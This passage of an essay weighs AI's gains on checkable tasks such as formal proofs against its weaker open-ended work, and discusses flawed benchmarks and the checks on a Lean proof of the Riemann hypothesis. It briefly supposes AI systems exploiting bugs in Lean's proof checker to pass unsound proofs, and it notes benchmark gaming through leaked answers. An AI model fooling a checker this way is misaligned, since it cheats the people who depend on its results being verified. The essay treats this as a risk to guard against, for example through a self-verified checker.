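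That score shows that a system can be near the top in one kind of work and mediocre in another, as judged by the people who have to maintain the result. It doesn't show that the model is worse than people, because maintainers reject many human contributions too.

Chatbots also make mistakes on much easier questions. In October 2026 a non-profit tested seven of them on how to vote in the American midterm elections, and 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) puts the rate at one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. People who follow bad advice may lose their vote. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit got comparable results on the ordinary website. A careful person could have looked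 up the right answers, which were public, so this is a failure of reliability more than of ability.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. They still expect rapid progress to continue and call AI transformative. The gap would make sense if models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can reward them for correct answers.

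The gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended work could close in two ways. Abilities learned on checkable tasks might carry over to open-ended work, or developers might find better ways to judge that work. If neither happens, AI could move further ahead of people in mathematics while remaining an inconsistent assistant in law, management or teaching. The gap could widen even if AI improved at both, as long as it improved faster on checkable tasks.

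### Whether benchmark scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith think that even the good scores are misleading, because test questions and answers leak into training data, many tests contain errors, and developers optimise for whatever the tests measure. The last problem is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

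Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Leaked answers make a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. About 82 problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the others would score only about 84%. The best models' reported scores were already near 80%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

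Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 19 points too high.

Some of the same suspicion applies to FrontierMath, because OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. But leaked answers can't explain a proof of an open problem, and a confident tone or tidy formatting won't help a proof pass a checker that verifies every step.

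Goodhart's law could still apply if a system learned to fool the checker. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in the small program Lean uses to accept or reject proofs. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

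The Riemann proof went through unusually thorough checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe four.

1. Experts had already confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same result.
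3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not an easier one with the same name.
4. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including con-leche. They worked on an exported copy that no malicious code in the original could affect.

Landgrebe and Smith's criticism therefore has almost no force against this result, except as a point about selection. Companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the ones they don't, so a list of proofs doesn't reveal how often the models succeed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a report that most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt each, but the success rate also depends on how many prompts failed.

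Yudkowsky points out, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that this objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most problems, because people had named it in advance as a sign of very capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible. The 2026 proofs count against their prediction that machines will fail on truly new material, but only in mathematics.

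### From separate fields to general intelligence

Chess, Go and mathematics are a biased sample for predicting whether machines will stop at the human level in general intelligence, because they were chosen from fields where machines have already passed people. A fairer sample would include every field where machines have come close to the best people, such as forecasting and persuasion. Tests in those two fields in 2024 and 2025 mostly put AI near trained people or a little behind them, though these results are too old to show a lasting plateau.

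The sample is also biased towards fields with clear rules and quick feedback. If machines could overtake people in every field where a computer can check the results, but in no others, the list of their victories would still grow every year, and the limit would not be apparent until the checkable fields ran out. More victories of this kind would therefore add little to the argument, and far less than a clear lead in something like running a school.

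The argument is nevertheless better than it was in 1997. A collection of programs like Deep Blue would have been a set of separate tools, with no general intelligence to decide which one to use. Claude Fable 5, which helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. When one system improves in many fields at once, it is more reasonable to suspect that the gains come from a shared ability, which could carry over to other fields.

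But general intelligence also includes abilities that none of these victories tested well, such as choosing a worthwhile problem, or learning from a mistake and not repeating it. KataGo couldn't learn from its mistakes in this way, and people did much of the choosing in the work on the Jacobian and Riemann problems. Chess programs soon stopped needing human partners, but those partners contributed judgement about moves, which the programs could improve on their own because every game ended with a clear result. It may take years to find out that a research problem was badly chosen, so the history of chess is weak evidence that machines will learn to choose problems as quickly.
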